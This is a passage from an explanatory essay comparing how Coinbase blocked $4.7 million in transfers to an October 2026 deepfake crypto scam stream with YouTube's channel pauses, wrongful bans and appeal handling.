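Payment companies can block transfers to a scam without knowing whether anyone has stolen a channel. Coinbase did this when it blocked $4.7 million in transfers to the fake Tesla event of October 2026. The customers were logged in and approved the payments themselves, so a system that looked for intruders would have found nothing wrong. Capstone Technologies Group's *Coinbase Blocks $4.7 Million in Transfers to Elon Musk Deepfake Scam*, which summarizes a report by the news site BleepingComputer, says that many of these customers had used the exchange for years.

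According to Colliander, machine learning models rated the risk of each transfer as customers made it. An AI agent then explained to them how such scams usually work and questioned the offer. The agent handled every flagged transfer without human help.

An exchange can justify acting on weaker evidence than YouTube. If the "hundreds" of customers who tried to pay were 500, the average attempt was about $10,000. If a delay costs an honest customer $10, the exchange should delay a payment whenever the probability of fraud is above 0.1%. The exchange also gets better evidence, because a wallet created that day and receiving money from hundreds of strangers is much more suspicious than a channel with a new name.

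Coinbase has not said how many legitimate payments its system held up. Arntz notes that the $4.7 million never left customers' accounts, which matters because cryptocurrency payments usually can't be reversed.

An exchange can protect only its own customers this way. Coinbase customers made about 27% of the ether payments in Vakilinia's 2022 sample. If that share still held and Coinbase blocked 91% of those payments, the same share of the money it blocked in October, it would stop about a quarter of the total. Victims who pay from a wallet on their own computer have no company in between to warn them.

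None of the reports on the October stream identifies the channel as stolen. If the scammers opened it themselves, YouTube's pause would not have applied, even if the pause had existed at the time, but Coinbase's system would have worked just as well. An exchange that has flagged a wallet could also send its address to YouTube, which could look for streams with a QR code that leads to it. YouTube could then end the broadcast after the first few attempted payments, which would also protect customers of other exchanges.

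### What mistakes cost owners

In early October 2024, YouTube removed a number of channels for spam and deceptive practices, then admitted that this was a mistake. Android Authority's *YouTube's recent wave of bans is the result of a bug* (2024) reports that the owners could not watch videos or listen to music on the platform, lost access to subscriptions they had paid for, including YouTube Premium and YouTube TV, and found their playlists gone. YouTube later said that it had reinstated all the channels, according to PhoneArena's *YouTube starts restoring accounts, playlists, and channels accidentally removed by a "bug"*.

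The pause introduced in 2026 would have done much less damage, since a paused channel stays online and its owner can still use the rest of YouTube. But the 2024 episode suggests that many mistakes can happen at once, which the formula for pausing does not account for. A faulty update could pause thousands of legitimate channels on the same day, and the security teams could not review them all within 24 hours. YouTube could limit the damage by capping the number of automatic pauses per day and having a person investigate the cause when the system reaches the cap.

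How much harm a mistake does also depends on how easily the owner can reach someone at YouTube. When YouTube launched a recovery assistant for hacked channels in July 2025, PPC Land reported that members of its Partner Program, which lets creators earn money, could also contact a support team once they had recovered their Google account. Other owners had to write to YouTube's account on X. The assistant worked only in English at first and now also works in Spanish and Portuguese.

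If YouTube terminates a channel because of a hijacker's broadcast, the owner has to recover the Google account before appealing, because Google warns that it may otherwise reject the appeal. In November 2025, several creators said that YouTube had rejected their appeals within minutes, and they doubted that anyone had read them, according to PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals*. YouTube maintained that its staff review appeals manually.
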